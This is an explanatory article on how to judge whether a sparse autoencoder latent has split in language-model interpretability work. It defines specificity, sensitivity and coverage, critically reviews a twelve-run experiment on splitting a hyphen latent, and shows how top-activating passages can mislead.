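# How to tell whether a sparse autoencoder feature has split

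## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for a feature to split

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. These parts are learned units called latents, and each typically responds to one recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. When researchers train a second autoencoder with more latents on the same activity, they often find several narrow latents where the first had a single broad one, which they call feature splitting. It can be hard to tell whether a feature has split, partly because people use "it has split" for claims of quite different strength.

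A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Pattern" may become "P" followed by "attern". At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the layer's activations. At the end, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

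Interpreting a layer neuron by neuron works poorly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, so that one neuron takes part in many combinations. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these combinations.

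### The autoencoder

Write $x$ for the activations at one token, a list of $n$ numbers. The autoencoder has $M$ latents, usually far more than $n$. Its encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from those values. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two steps as

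$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

To compute a latent's activation, the encoder multiplies $x$ by one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds the latent's bias, and applies $\sigma$, which in its simplest form turns negative values into zero. With a bias of −2, a product of 3.2 gives an activation of 1.2, and a product of 1.5 gives zero because the sum is negative. The decoder has one direction per latent, a unit-length column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $n$ entries. To form the reconstruction, it multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation (1.2 in the first case), sums the results, and adds a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$.

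Training adjusts both halves to make one quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), while Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of nonzero latents. Other designs have no penalty and instead keep only the $K$ largest activations at each token. Without some constraint of this kind, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents at every token, and none of them would need to correspond to anything recognisable.

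Researchers call the number of latents active at one token L0, and usually report its average over many tokens. A higher $\lambda$ gives a lower L0 and a worse reconstruction. To test how much the reconstruction errors matter, they replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ as the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. In this test, the main autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with 4,096 latents, kept 79% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and one with 131,072 latents kept 94.5%.

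The full set of latents is the dictionary, and its width, $M$, is the number of latents it contains. Researchers choose $M$ before training starts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes it from the unknown number of features that the model represents. The Gemma Scope dictionaries range from about 16,000 latents to about a million.

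Width and L0 determine how often the average latent fires. If 50 latents are active at a typical token, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384 fires on 50/16,384 of tokens, or 0.3%. In a dictionary of 524,288, it fires on about 0.01%. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at six widths across this range for studying splitting. Most latents fired less often as the width grew, though a cluster of very frequent ones remained. So rarer latents in a wider dictionary are not in themselves evidence of a split. The added latents may track things that the narrower dictionary missed.

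### Latents and features

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) defines a latent as the activation that the encoder computes, paired with the direction that the decoder adds to the reconstruction. A feature is a property of the text or of the model's computation that a latent may track, such as "this token is in Arabic script". Latents are part of the autoencoder, so anyone with the weights can inspect them. But the claim that a latent tracks a particular feature is a hypothesis, which may be wrong or hold for only some of the latent's activations.

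Earlier work used "feature" for both the dictionary's latents and the model's own features, which is why the name "feature splitting" stuck, although strictly speaking it is latents that split. This usage makes it easy to slide from "the wider dictionary has three latents here" to "the model has three features here". Looking at the dictionary is enough to establish only the first claim.

### Feature splitting

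Bricken and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries of increasing width on the same layer, with the same sparsity coefficient. They noticed that the latents came in clusters, such as several for Arabic script and several for base64 (binary data written as letters, digits and two symbols), and that the clusters grew with the dictionary. They called this feature splitting. One latent was specific to base64 at a width of 512, three at 4,096, and many more at 16,384. Common words behaved similarly. In one of the wider dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the token "the", in different contexts.

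Each dictionary in such a series comes from its own training run, so no latent divides during training, and the wider dictionary contains no record of the narrower one. Researchers assign the labels "parent" and "child" afterwards, by comparing the two dictionaries and deciding which latents belong together. These relationships need not form a tree. Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one width could both split and merge to form the latents at the next.

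The children of one parent are alike mostly in their decoder directions. In the base64 case, Bricken and colleagues found that the children's encoder weights were also similar, but less so than their decoder directions. The children therefore add much the same thing to the reconstruction, but on different tokens.

Some writers use the term even when there is no narrower dictionary to compare with. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents in a single Gemma Scope dictionary that both matched "starts with the letter L", one firing on tokens with a lowercase l and the other on tokens with a capital. They count this as a split because they compare the latents with a category that a person chose, and they note that whether one latent or two is more useful may depend on the purpose. Usually, a split means that several more specific latents replace one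 latent when the dictionary becomes wider, which gives the split a parent latent that can be tested.

### Three things "it has split" can mean

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a simple example of splitting in which separate latents for question marks, periods and commas replace a latent for punctuation marks. A researcher who reports such a split could be making any of three claims.

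One claim is about meaning, namely that the wider dictionary contains a latent that fires on question marks and little else. A researcher can establish this by studying that latent alone. But it would also be true if the wider dictionary had kept the broad punctuation latent and added a question-mark latent beside it, in which case nothing has been replaced.

Another is a claim about coverage: between them, the new latents fire wherever the punctuation latent used to fire. This takes a comparison of both dictionaries on the same tokens. Each child may have a perfectly clear meaning while semicolons, which the parent handled, now activate none of them. Suvorikova and colleagues describe the ideal case mathematically. Let the parent's activation be $z$, and divide all inputs into sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Child $i$ has activation $z$ on inputs in $A_i$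 and zero elsewhere, so that

$$\sum_i h_i(x) = z(x)$$

on every input. In this model the children also share the parent's decoder direction. It follows that the ideal split leaves the training objective exactly where it was: the reconstruction is the same, and one latent is active wherever one was active before. For a split to pay, then, the children have to differ from one another in direction as well, so that each fits its own share of the inputs better than the parent could. Real splits do depart from the ideal in this way. Bricken and colleagues found that finer latents also differed in the next tokens they predicted. On coverage their wording was cautious: the three base64 latents "seem to jointly cover" the activations of the old one.

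The strongest claim, which is about use, is that the model itself handles question marks, periods and commas differently, and that the new latents follow that difference. This claim can be false even when both weaker claims are true. Shi and colleagues point out that a finer division could reflect structure in the model, or could improve the autoencoder's score without recovering any additional feature. The model may also rely on the general concept of a punctuation mark even though no latent stands for it after the split. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits a hierarchy of concepts, which would make a split poor evidence that the model lacks the broader concept. Whether a model has a fixed set of "true features" at all remains open. For claims about use, Shi and colleagues ask for an intervention showing that changing the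 feature changes the model's behaviour through the pathway specified in the claim.

### The usual checks

In practice, most judgements rest on three checks of the new latents. *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* describes attempts to split a latent for hyphens. It applied all three checks to a latent that seemed to respond to the hyphen after a counting word, as in "multi-disciplinary" or "single-spaced".

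- Top-activating contexts are the passages in a large body of text where the latent reaches its highest activations, and here they followed the pattern of a counting word and a hyphen.
- Boosted logits are the possible next tokens whose scores the latent raises most, by an estimate from its decoder direction and the model's later weights, and here they were words that make sense after "multi-".
- Contrast prompts are texts that differ in one respect, and here the hyphen in "I'm a multi-millionaire" activated the latent strongly while those in "long-standing" and "3-point landing" did not.

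Each check concerns one latent at a time, so a good result mainly supports a claim about what that latent means. Assessing coverage requires considering all the child latents together.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A claim about what a latent means involves two properties, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity and sensitivity. A latent is specific if the claimed context is usually present when it fires, and sensitive if it usually fires when the context is present. A latent can have one property without the other. Other papers call these precision and recall.

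Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains 300 hyphens, 100 of which follow a counting word. A narrow latent fires on 50 tokens, and 45 of those are hyphens after a counting word. Its specificity is 45/50, or 90%, and its sensitivity is 45/100, or 45%. Someone who reads only the passages where it fires will find the description right nine times in ten but won't see that the latent misses more than half the cases. A broad latent that fires on all 300 hyphens and nothing else detects hyphens after counting words with 100% sensitivity but only 33% specificity.

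Specificity means something different in medicine, where it is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. By that definition, the narrow latent would score 9,895 out of 9,900, or 99.95%, and almost any latent that seldom fires would also score very high.

The same arithmetic gives coverage if we replace the claimed context with the tokens that activate the parent. If at least one child fires on 240 of the 300 hyphens that activated the parent, the children cover 80% of the parent's activations, regardless of what each child represents.

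In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script latent fired, so it was over 600 times as common among those tokens as in the training text. The latent still missed some Arabic. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fired on all five. A gap in one latent's sensitivity can therefore be a sign that the feature is split across sibling latents. It can also be a sign of feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers.

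Specificity and sensitivity depend on the autoencoder's settings as well as on what the model represents. Chanin and colleagues searched many Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latent that best matched "starts with this letter" for each letter of the alphabet. These latents tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in dictionaries with a high L0. If a researcher compares a narrow dictionary with a wide one at a different L0, one may therefore have more specific latents because of its L0 rather than its width.

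## A training experiment: twelve attempts to split a hyphen feature

The latent for hyphens that follow counting words comes from *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*, an undated write-up of a small experiment by one researcher. People who want narrower latents normally train a wider dictionary on all their text and then look for latents that have split. This researcher wanted to choose one broad latent and get the narrower latents it splits into with less training. The researcher had to decide after each training run whether the latent had split, and reports a verdict for twelve runs. The weights from four of them are in wenxus's *sparse_autoencoder*, a repository from around 2024 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

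### The parent latent and the four requirements

The experiment used gelu-1l, a one-layer language model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had worked on the same model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, which repeats the main experiments of Bricken and colleagues. A matrix reduces the activations of the layer's 2,048 neurons to an output of 512 numbers. It discards three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activity, so those dimensions cannot affect the model's predictions. Nanda therefore suggested training autoencoders on the output instead of the activations. The researcher who ran this experiment did so, which made the autoencoders a quarter of the size.

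In a dictionary of 512 latents, latent 240 fired on hyphens in many contexts, including "single-camera", "long-standing", "8-speed", "60-day" and "small-scale". The next tokens it boosted most included "digit", "second", "person", "quarter", "lap" and "month". This parent latent was already somewhat lopsided, because it fired on hyphens after adjectives as well as numbers, but most of the words it boosted suit a hyphen after a number, as in "three-digit" or "30-second".

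The narrower latent, for hyphens after counting words, came from another dictionary, called run-25, which had 4,096 latents. It met four requirements:

1. On the hyphen in "I'm a multi-millionaire", it is the most active latent in the dictionary, and no other latent comes close.
2. The tokens that activate it most follow the pattern of a counting word and a hyphen.
3. The tokens it boosts most make sense after "multi-".
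4. The hyphens in "that encapsulated the long-standing" and "A 3-point landing" do not activate it much.

Requiring the latent to be the most active one goes beyond the three usual checks, presumably to rule out cases where several latents jointly represent the same hyphen.

None of the four has a numeric threshold. Suppose a latent reaches 5.0 on "multi-millionaire" and 1.5 on "long-standing", while the runner-up reaches 3.5 on "multi-millionaire". Readers would disagree about whether the latent passes. The description of the latent is also imprecise. The "3" in "3-point" expresses a count as plainly as "multi" does, so the contrast prompt only makes sense if the latent is for counts written as words.

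The requirements also describe only one child. The researcher evidently wanted three, because one run's result is "2/3", with no latent for hyphens after a number. Judging by the prompts, the remaining child was for words like "long-standing". The write-up's section on success criteria lists only the properties of latent 240 itself.

### The runs

The researcher varied four settings:

- **Text.** Some runs used the whole dataset, and others used only text that activated latent 240 above a value of 2.
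- **Starting weights.** These were either random or copied from the 512-latent dictionary.
- **Normalisation.** In some runs the researcher scaled the decoder directions to length one at the start.
- **Loss.** Some runs set latent 240's activation to zero when computing the loss, so that other latents had to reconstruct whatever it would have supplied.

All the runs had 4,096 latents except run 12, which had 512. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.

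| Run | Seed | Text | Starting weights | Normalised at start | Latent 240 zeroed in loss | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | all | copied | yes | yes | yes, "not robust" |
| 2 | 10 | all | copied | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 10 | all | copied | no | yes | no |
| 4 | 10 | filtered | random | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | 49 | filtered | random | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | 42 | filtered | random | yes | no | yes |
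| 7 | 42 | filtered | copied | no | no | yes |
| 8 | 48 | filtered | copied | no | no | yes |
| 9 | 43 | filtered | copied | no | no | yes |
| 10 | 42 | filtered | copied | yes | no | no |
| 11 | 43 | filtered | copied | no (but see below) | yes | two of three children |
| 12 (512 latents) | 42 | filtered | random | yes | no | no |

### Whether filtering ensured success

Filtering the text did not guarantee a split, although the researcher concluded that it "ensured feature splitting success". Run 10 used filtered text and failed. Its weights were both copied and normalised. Two otherwise identical runs succeeded, run 7 with weights that were only copied and run 6 with weights that were only normalised. So with this seed, copying and normalising together prevented a split, but neither did so alone.

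Run 12 also failed on filtered text, which is less surprising because it had fewer latents than run 6. The two runs were otherwise identical, so filtering was not enough without the additional latents. Filtering was not strictly necessary either, since run 1 split latent 240 on unfiltered text. But that result depended on the seed, because run 2 repeated run 1 with a different seed and failed.

The weaker claim, that filtering makes a split more likely, has some support. At a width of 4,096, six of the eight filtered runs succeeded fully, against one of the three unfiltered runs. But the sample is small. If filtering made no difference and the seven successes were spread at random across the eleven runs, at least six of them would be in filtered runs 28% of the time.

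A larger problem is that all three unfiltered runs also changed the loss, so no pair of runs differs in filtering alone. Run 11 allows the closest comparison because it used filtered text, copied weights and the changed loss. The write-up's results table lists it as not normalised. If that is right, its counterpart is run 3, and filtering improved the result from a failure to two children out of three. But the description of run 11 mentions normalisation, in which case its counterparts are runs 1 and 2, and run 1 split the feature without filtering. In either case, the runs being compared also used different seeds.

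The table has no comparison run with 4,096 latents, random starting weights, the standard loss and all the text. The researcher did train dictionaries of this size on unfiltered text and reports that they "did not consistently" split latent 240, but the write-up does not give their number, seeds or individual results. The researcher also states that copying the weights and changing the loss were each ineffective on their own, but the write-up omits the same details for this claim, and no run in the table used either change alone on unfiltered text.

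Runs 4, 5 and 6 are the best evidence for filtering, because they changed nothing else about ordinary training and all three succeeded. But a method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed in three runs out of three about 5% of the time. The result also covers only one latent in one small model, and the researcher suggests trying other latents next.

### How much text the runs used

Run 9 split latent 240 with 26.2 million tokens, while other runs used 2 billion, about 76 times as many. Nanda's replication used batches of 4,096 tokens, and at that size 26.2 million tokens is about 6,400 training steps. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023) gives a typical length of more than 60,000 steps for autoencoders on one-layer models, with the same batch size.

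Run 9 trained on 26.2 million tokens, which is short for a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but not absurdly short. It had about 6,400 tokens per latent. By comparison, *Jbloom's workspace*, a public log of training runs, records a dictionary of 98,304 latents trained for a splitting experiment on the language model GPT-2. That dictionary trained on 300 million tokens, or roughly 3,050 per latent.

The researcher credits the saving to the combination of filtering and copied weights. But run 9 shows only that 26.2 million tokens were enough for that run. Runs 7 and 8 had the same settings and may have split just as early, then kept training. No run with random starting weights stopped at 26.2 million tokens, so the contribution of the copied weights is unknown. The researcher leaves this comparison to future work, along with measuring the compute needed for filtering, which requires running the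 model and the narrow dictionary over all the text to decide what to keep.

It is also unclear how much the filter removed. The write-up puts the filtered data at about 72% of the dataset and describes the procedure as filtering tokens. A latent for hyphens cannot exceed 2 on 72% of all tokens, so the figure more likely counts whole texts that contain at least one such token. The size of the dataset fits this reading. Nanda's *c4-code-tokenized-2b* has between 1 million and 10 million rows. If the "2b" in its name means 2 billion tokens, the average row has between 200 and 2,000 tokens. Suppose latent 240 exceeds 2 on a fraction $p$ of tokens, scattered independently through the text. The share of rows with at least one such token is then

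$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in a row. For this to equal 0.72, $p$ must be about 0.64% if rows have 200 tokens and 0.064% if they have 2,000. Both are believable rates for a latent that responds to hyphens.

If the filter kept whole texts, it would have kept every token on which latent 240 exceeded 2, along with 72% of the original text. Such tokens would then be only 1/0.72, or 1.39, times as common as before. It would be surprising if so small a change turned an unreliable split into a nearly certain one, which is another reason to want the missing unfiltered run. Also, since 72% of 2 billion is 1.44 billion, a filtered run of 2 billion tokens must have used some of the text twice, unless the 2 billion refers to the size of the dataset rather than the length of the run.

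Even if the filter was mild, it meant that the parent's dictionary trained on ordinary text and the children's dictionary trained on text with more hyphens, where a separate latent for each kind of hyphen is more useful. A dictionary as wide as the children's but trained on ordinary text might not contain the same children. This may not matter to someone who only wants a closer look at hyphens, but it matters for any claim that widening the dictionary split the latent.

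### Why activation sizes need a common scale

To decide which latent is most active on a hyphen, the researcher compared the activations of different latents. Such a comparison is safe only if their decoder directions have the same length. Take a latent with activation $a$ and direction $d$. Multiplying its encoder weights and bias by a positive number $c$, and dividing its direction by $c$, leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged:

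$$(c\,a)\left(\frac{d}{c}\right) = a\,d$$

The autoencoder's output is exactly the same, but the latent now appears $c$ times as active.

Take two latents that both fire on the hyphen in "multi-millionaire":

| Latent | Activation | Length of direction | Size of contribution | Activation if the direction had length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

P's raw activation is three times Q's, and no other latent comes close to it. But Q contributes more to the reconstruction, and when both directions are rescaled to length one, Q is the most active latent and P is close behind. P therefore meets the requirement before rescaling and fails it afterward, although rescaling doesn't change what either latent does.

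*Normalizing sparse autoencoders* notes that the earliest sparse autoencoders avoided this problem by holding every decoder direction to unit length. Without that constraint, an autoencoder could also halve an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

Indirect evidence suggests that the decoder directions in the hyphen experiment had unequal lengths. If every direction in the 512-latent dictionary had length one, normalising the copied weights would not have changed them. Runs 7 and 10 had the same seed and differed only in this step, so they should then have produced the same dictionary, but only one split latent 240. Either the lengths differed from one, or something other than the listed settings varied between runs, in which case the other same-seed comparisons are less reliable than they look. Nanda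 reports a bug in the code for the replication, which removed the part of each update that pointed along a decoder direction but never reset the direction's length to one. A step at right angles to a direction makes it slightly longer, so the lengths could drift during training.

Unequal lengths could also affect the finding that copied weights gave faster convergence and a lower loss. The researcher did not normalise the directions in any of the three successful filtered runs with copied weights. If the reported loss includes an L1 penalty, longer directions would lower the loss without improving the reconstruction.

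Multiplying each activation by the length of the latent's direction before comparing fixes this problem. Anyone can do this for runs 1, 4, 7 and 11, whose weights are in the repository. Each file is 16.8 megabytes, the size of an encoder and a decoder for 4,096 latents and 512 outputs at four bytes per number. The repository doesn't include the weights for runs 9 and 10, even though the efficiency figure and the clearest failure come from those runs.

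Even if the lengths were equal, small differences in activation would not be meaningful. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, who proposed a different design called the Gated Sparse Autoencoder, point out that an L1 penalty leads to shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of activations. Shrinkage might explain why one latent is a few per cent more active than the next. The requirement can also reject a good child. A wide dictionary might represent the hyphen in "multi-millionaire" with two latents, one for any hyphen and one for the counting word before it. If the general latent is more active, the specific one fails, even if it fires on exactly the right tokens.

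### Searching thousands of latents for a match

The researcher found candidates with a tool that takes a short prompt and returns the latents that its tokens activate most. Some latent will rank first on the hyphen in "multi-millionaire" whether or not anything has split, yet the same prompt is also used as evidence that this latent is the right one. It would be fairer to choose the latent with one prompt and measure it on others, such as "multi-purpose" or "single-spaced".

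The number of candidates matters as well. Suppose that one latent in a thousand would meet all the requirements by accident. The chance of finding at least one in a dictionary of 4,096 is then

$$1-0.999^{4096} \approx 98\%$$

and in a dictionary of 512 it is only 40%. The wide dictionary would usually seem to contain a child and the narrow one usually would not, even if the matching latents had nothing to do with latent 240. With an accidental match rate of one in 100,000, the figures would be 4% and 0.5%, and the problem would almost vanish. Nobody has measured the rate for these requirements.

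Runs 2, 3 and 10 each had 4,096 latents, and the researcher found no satisfactory match in any of them, so accidental matches cannot be close to universal. But the researcher knew which settings each run had used, and could have interpreted requirements such as "not a lot" to favor the hoped-for result. Fixed thresholds would remove most of this leeway, as would having someone judge the latents without knowing which run they came from. Publishing the activations behind each verdict (the values on the three prompts and the value of the runner-up) would also let readers apply a stricter rule.

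### What became of latent 240

The write-up does not report coverage, the share of latent 240's hyphens that activate at least one child. This matters most for runs 7, 8 and 9, which began with a copy of latent 240 and used the standard loss. Nothing in their set-up forced that copy to become narrower or disappear. If the copy kept firing on all hyphens while new latents fired only on particular kinds, the dictionary gained some detail but the latent did not split. The copy might also have remained but stopped firing on some hyphens because of feature absorption, which led Chanin and colleagues to conclude that the splitting of hierarchical features is not robust.

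The changed loss caused a different problem in runs that also used copied weights. During the early batches, latent 240 was still the most active latent on the hyphens in "multi-purpose", "long-term" and "3-point", even though the loss counted its activation as zero. Other latents overtook it after a few batches. This probably happened because training barely adjusts a latent that the loss ignores, so latent 240's encoder kept working much as before. To be the most active latent in such a run, a child must therefore become more active than a leftover copy of its parent that adds nothing to the reconstruction during training. The researcher planned to study this replacement and to try speeding it up by resetting latent 240's decoder weights.

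Run 11 produced two of the three children, but they may cover less than two thirds of latent 240's activations. The missing child was the one for hyphens after numbers, the case that best fits the words latent 240 boosted. If hyphens after numbers made up 60% of latent 240's activations, the other two children could cover at most 40%. To find the real figure, one would run both dictionaries on the same unfiltered text and count only the tokens on which latent 240 exceeds 2, the threshold the researcher used for filtering. In runs with copied weights, the same count would show whether the old latent 240 was still firing alongside the children.

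## Top-activating tokens and the rest of the activation range

People usually find out what a latent responds to by reading the passages where it fires most strongly. This can mislead anyone judging whether a feature has split, because a broad latent and a narrow one can fire most strongly on the same passages. Also reading passages where the latents fire more weakly removes much of the ambiguity.

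### How researchers collect the passages

To collect these passages, researchers run the language model over a large sample of text, record the latent's activation at each token, and sort the tokens by activation. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens, taking only ten from any one passage, and displayed each with four tokens on either side. A latent's activation can depend on anything earlier in the passage, so a short excerpt may leave out whatever made it fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many latents fail to fire on shortened versions of the passages that activate them.

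Sampling rarely firing latents takes more text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through Google's Gemma 2 9B. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, 30% fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. In a dictionary of about 16,000, around 10% fired fewer than 200 times. Child latents come from the wider dictionary, so they are more likely to have too few activations to sample. When the researchers switched to text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share of latents in the wider dictionary that never fired fell to 1%.

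A feature dashboard is a page that collects the evidence about one latent. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dashboards for many dictionaries, lists a latent's activating passages, its density (the share of tokens on which it fires), the next tokens it boosts and suppresses most, and a short explanation written by a language model. For example, latent 4559 in a dictionary of 6,144 latents for GPT-2 has a density of 1.184%. Its dashboard uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the latent fires about 37,000 times. A list of the top 20 covers about one activation in 1,900.

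GPT-3.5's explanation for latent 4559 is "words related to technology and tools", but the tokens the latent boosts most are forms of "and", "&" and "/". Neuronpedia's explanation for a latent in a narrower dictionary of the same series is "technical details and historical information about various subjects", but most of the tokens that latent boosts end in a closing square bracket. Explanations this vague are little help in deciding whether a latent is a parent or a child.

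### A broad latent that looks narrow

Suppose a text contains 5,000 hyphens, 100 of which follow "multi". A latent in a wide dictionary fires on all 5,000, with activations that range evenly from 8 to 10 after "multi" and from 0 to 8 on the other hyphens. This latent has not split, but its 100 strongest activations all come after "multi". Someone who reads only the top 20 would describe it as a latent for the hyphen in "multi-" words, which fits only 2% of its activations, and would accept it as a child.

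A sample from the whole range exposes the mistake. Researchers often divide the range either into intervals of equal width (here 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on) or into deciles, which are ten groups with equal numbers of activations. With 20 passages, the results would be as follows:

| Choice of passages | Hyphens after "multi" | Other hyphens |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 | 0 |
| Two from each of ten equal intervals | 4 | 16 |
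| Two from each decile | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average |
| 20 at random from all activations | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average |

Sampling from equal intervals of activation strength helps show how a latent's meaning changes with strength, because it includes strong activations even when they are rare. But the raw count then overstates specificity, giving 4/20, or 20%. Weighting each interval by the number of activations in it corrects the estimate to 2%.

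Even a random sample has limits. If a fraction $q$ of a latent's activations don't fit the description, the chance that 20 random ones all fit is

$$(1-q)^{20}$$

Even if 20 randomly sampled activating passages all fit, the latent could still fire in the wrong context one time in seven, since a latent with that error rate has about a 5% chance of producing such a sample. This estimate doesn't apply to the 20 strongest activations, because they are not a random sample.

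Weak activations can make up most of a latent's contribution when there are enough of them, even though each has little effect. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most for the model's predictions, and suggest weighting activations by their size. Doing so changes little here. The 100 activations on hyphens after "multi" average 9 and add up to 900, while the other 4,900 average 4 and add up to 19,600, so the hyphens after "multi" account for only 4.4% of the total.

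### The interpretability illusion

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers already knew that relying on the strongest activations could be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, and in novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each set of top sentences suggested a clear but different meaning for the same neuron.

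The researchers tested whether this was typical. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activation space, which no one had reason to think were meaningful. Across four bodies of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

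Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction represents nothing in particular. Different bodies of text also occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, so each has its own cluster of similar sentences. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, as some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

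The study concerned neurons and whole-sentence representations, so its percentages do not apply to sparse autoencoder latents, but its advice to use several bodies of text does. A test for a suspected split also needs to compare the parent and children on the same text. Otherwise, two latents that respond to every hyphen could appear to specialise, one in business terms and the other in medical ones, because one latent's top-activating tokens came from news and the other's from journals.

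### A fuller check: the Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues went well beyond the strongest activations when they tested their Arabic-script latent. They gave each piece of text $s$ a score for how much likelier it would be in Arabic script than in the training text overall:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The right-hand side is easy to estimate because Arabic characters occupy known ranges of Unicode. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string entirely in Arabic characters scores about $\log(1/0.0013)$, or 6.6, while a string containing any other character gets a strongly negative score.

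This score let the researchers measure specificity at every activation strength. Specificity averaged 81% overall, but ranged from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation exceeded 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would have thought the latent almost perfectly specific. Still, most of its total activation came from Arabic text, whereas most of the total for the hyphen latent above came from its weaker activations.

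Weak activations can be less specific because a latent can also respond to properties whose directions partly overlap with the one its encoder detects. For example, if the encoder's product for a latent is 10 when Arabic is present and the bias is −2, the activation is 8. An overlapping property might give a product of 3, so the latent would fire at 1 on text that has nothing to do with Arabic. Bricken and colleagues similarly suggest that a latent at a slight angle to the ideal direction would behave inconsistently at low activations.

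The score also made it possible to find Arabic text on which the latent did not fire but sibling latents did. One sibling covers the prefix "al-". Another fires on the first token of Arabic characters that take up two tokens, while the main latent typically fires only on the last.

To combine specificity and sensitivity in one number, the researchers calculated the correlation between the latent's activation and whether the score was above zero. It was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. For a latent that is simply on or off, and a context as rare as Arabic, the correlation is roughly

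$$r\approx\sqrt{\text{specificity}\times\text{sensitivity}}$$

So a correlation of 0.74 could mean 55% specificity with perfect sensitivity, or the reverse. If the Arabic latent were simply on or off, its specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only an illustration, because the latent's activations vary in strength, but it shows why a correlation should be reported with specificity, sensitivity, or both.

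A low correlation can also come from a flaw in the score. The correlation for a base64 latent was only 0.38. The score treated base64 as a random string of base64 characters, so it was also high for hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F. The latent correctly did not fire on those, because the dictionary has a separate latent for them. The score for a DNA latent missed sequences containing spaces, such as "TGG AGT", on which the latent correctly fired.

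The ambiguity over "3-point" in the hyphen experiment would cause the same problem, so the researcher has to decide what the child is supposed to represent before calculating its correlation.

### Reading the whole range

Most properties are harder to define than a script, so Bricken and colleagues also had one author judge latents by reading. They divided each latent's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. The author scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The team sampled evenly across the range because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations.

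The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, for which the annotator could not form a hypothesis. Only five of the 14 points were for whether the active tokens fitted the interpretation. The rest were for the annotator's confidence, the interpretation's specificity and its fit with the boosted tokens. A latent could therefore score 12 even if some of its active tokens did not fit. Although the study had only one annotator, it is strong evidence that latents were easier to interpret than neurons. It is weaker evidence about how specific a typical latent was. The interpretations fitted intervals with stronger activations better than those with weaker ones.

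Later studies found the same decline. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent that activated most strongly on words such as "bombs" and "weapons", and more weakly on others, including "troops", "threat" and the "states" in "autonomous states".

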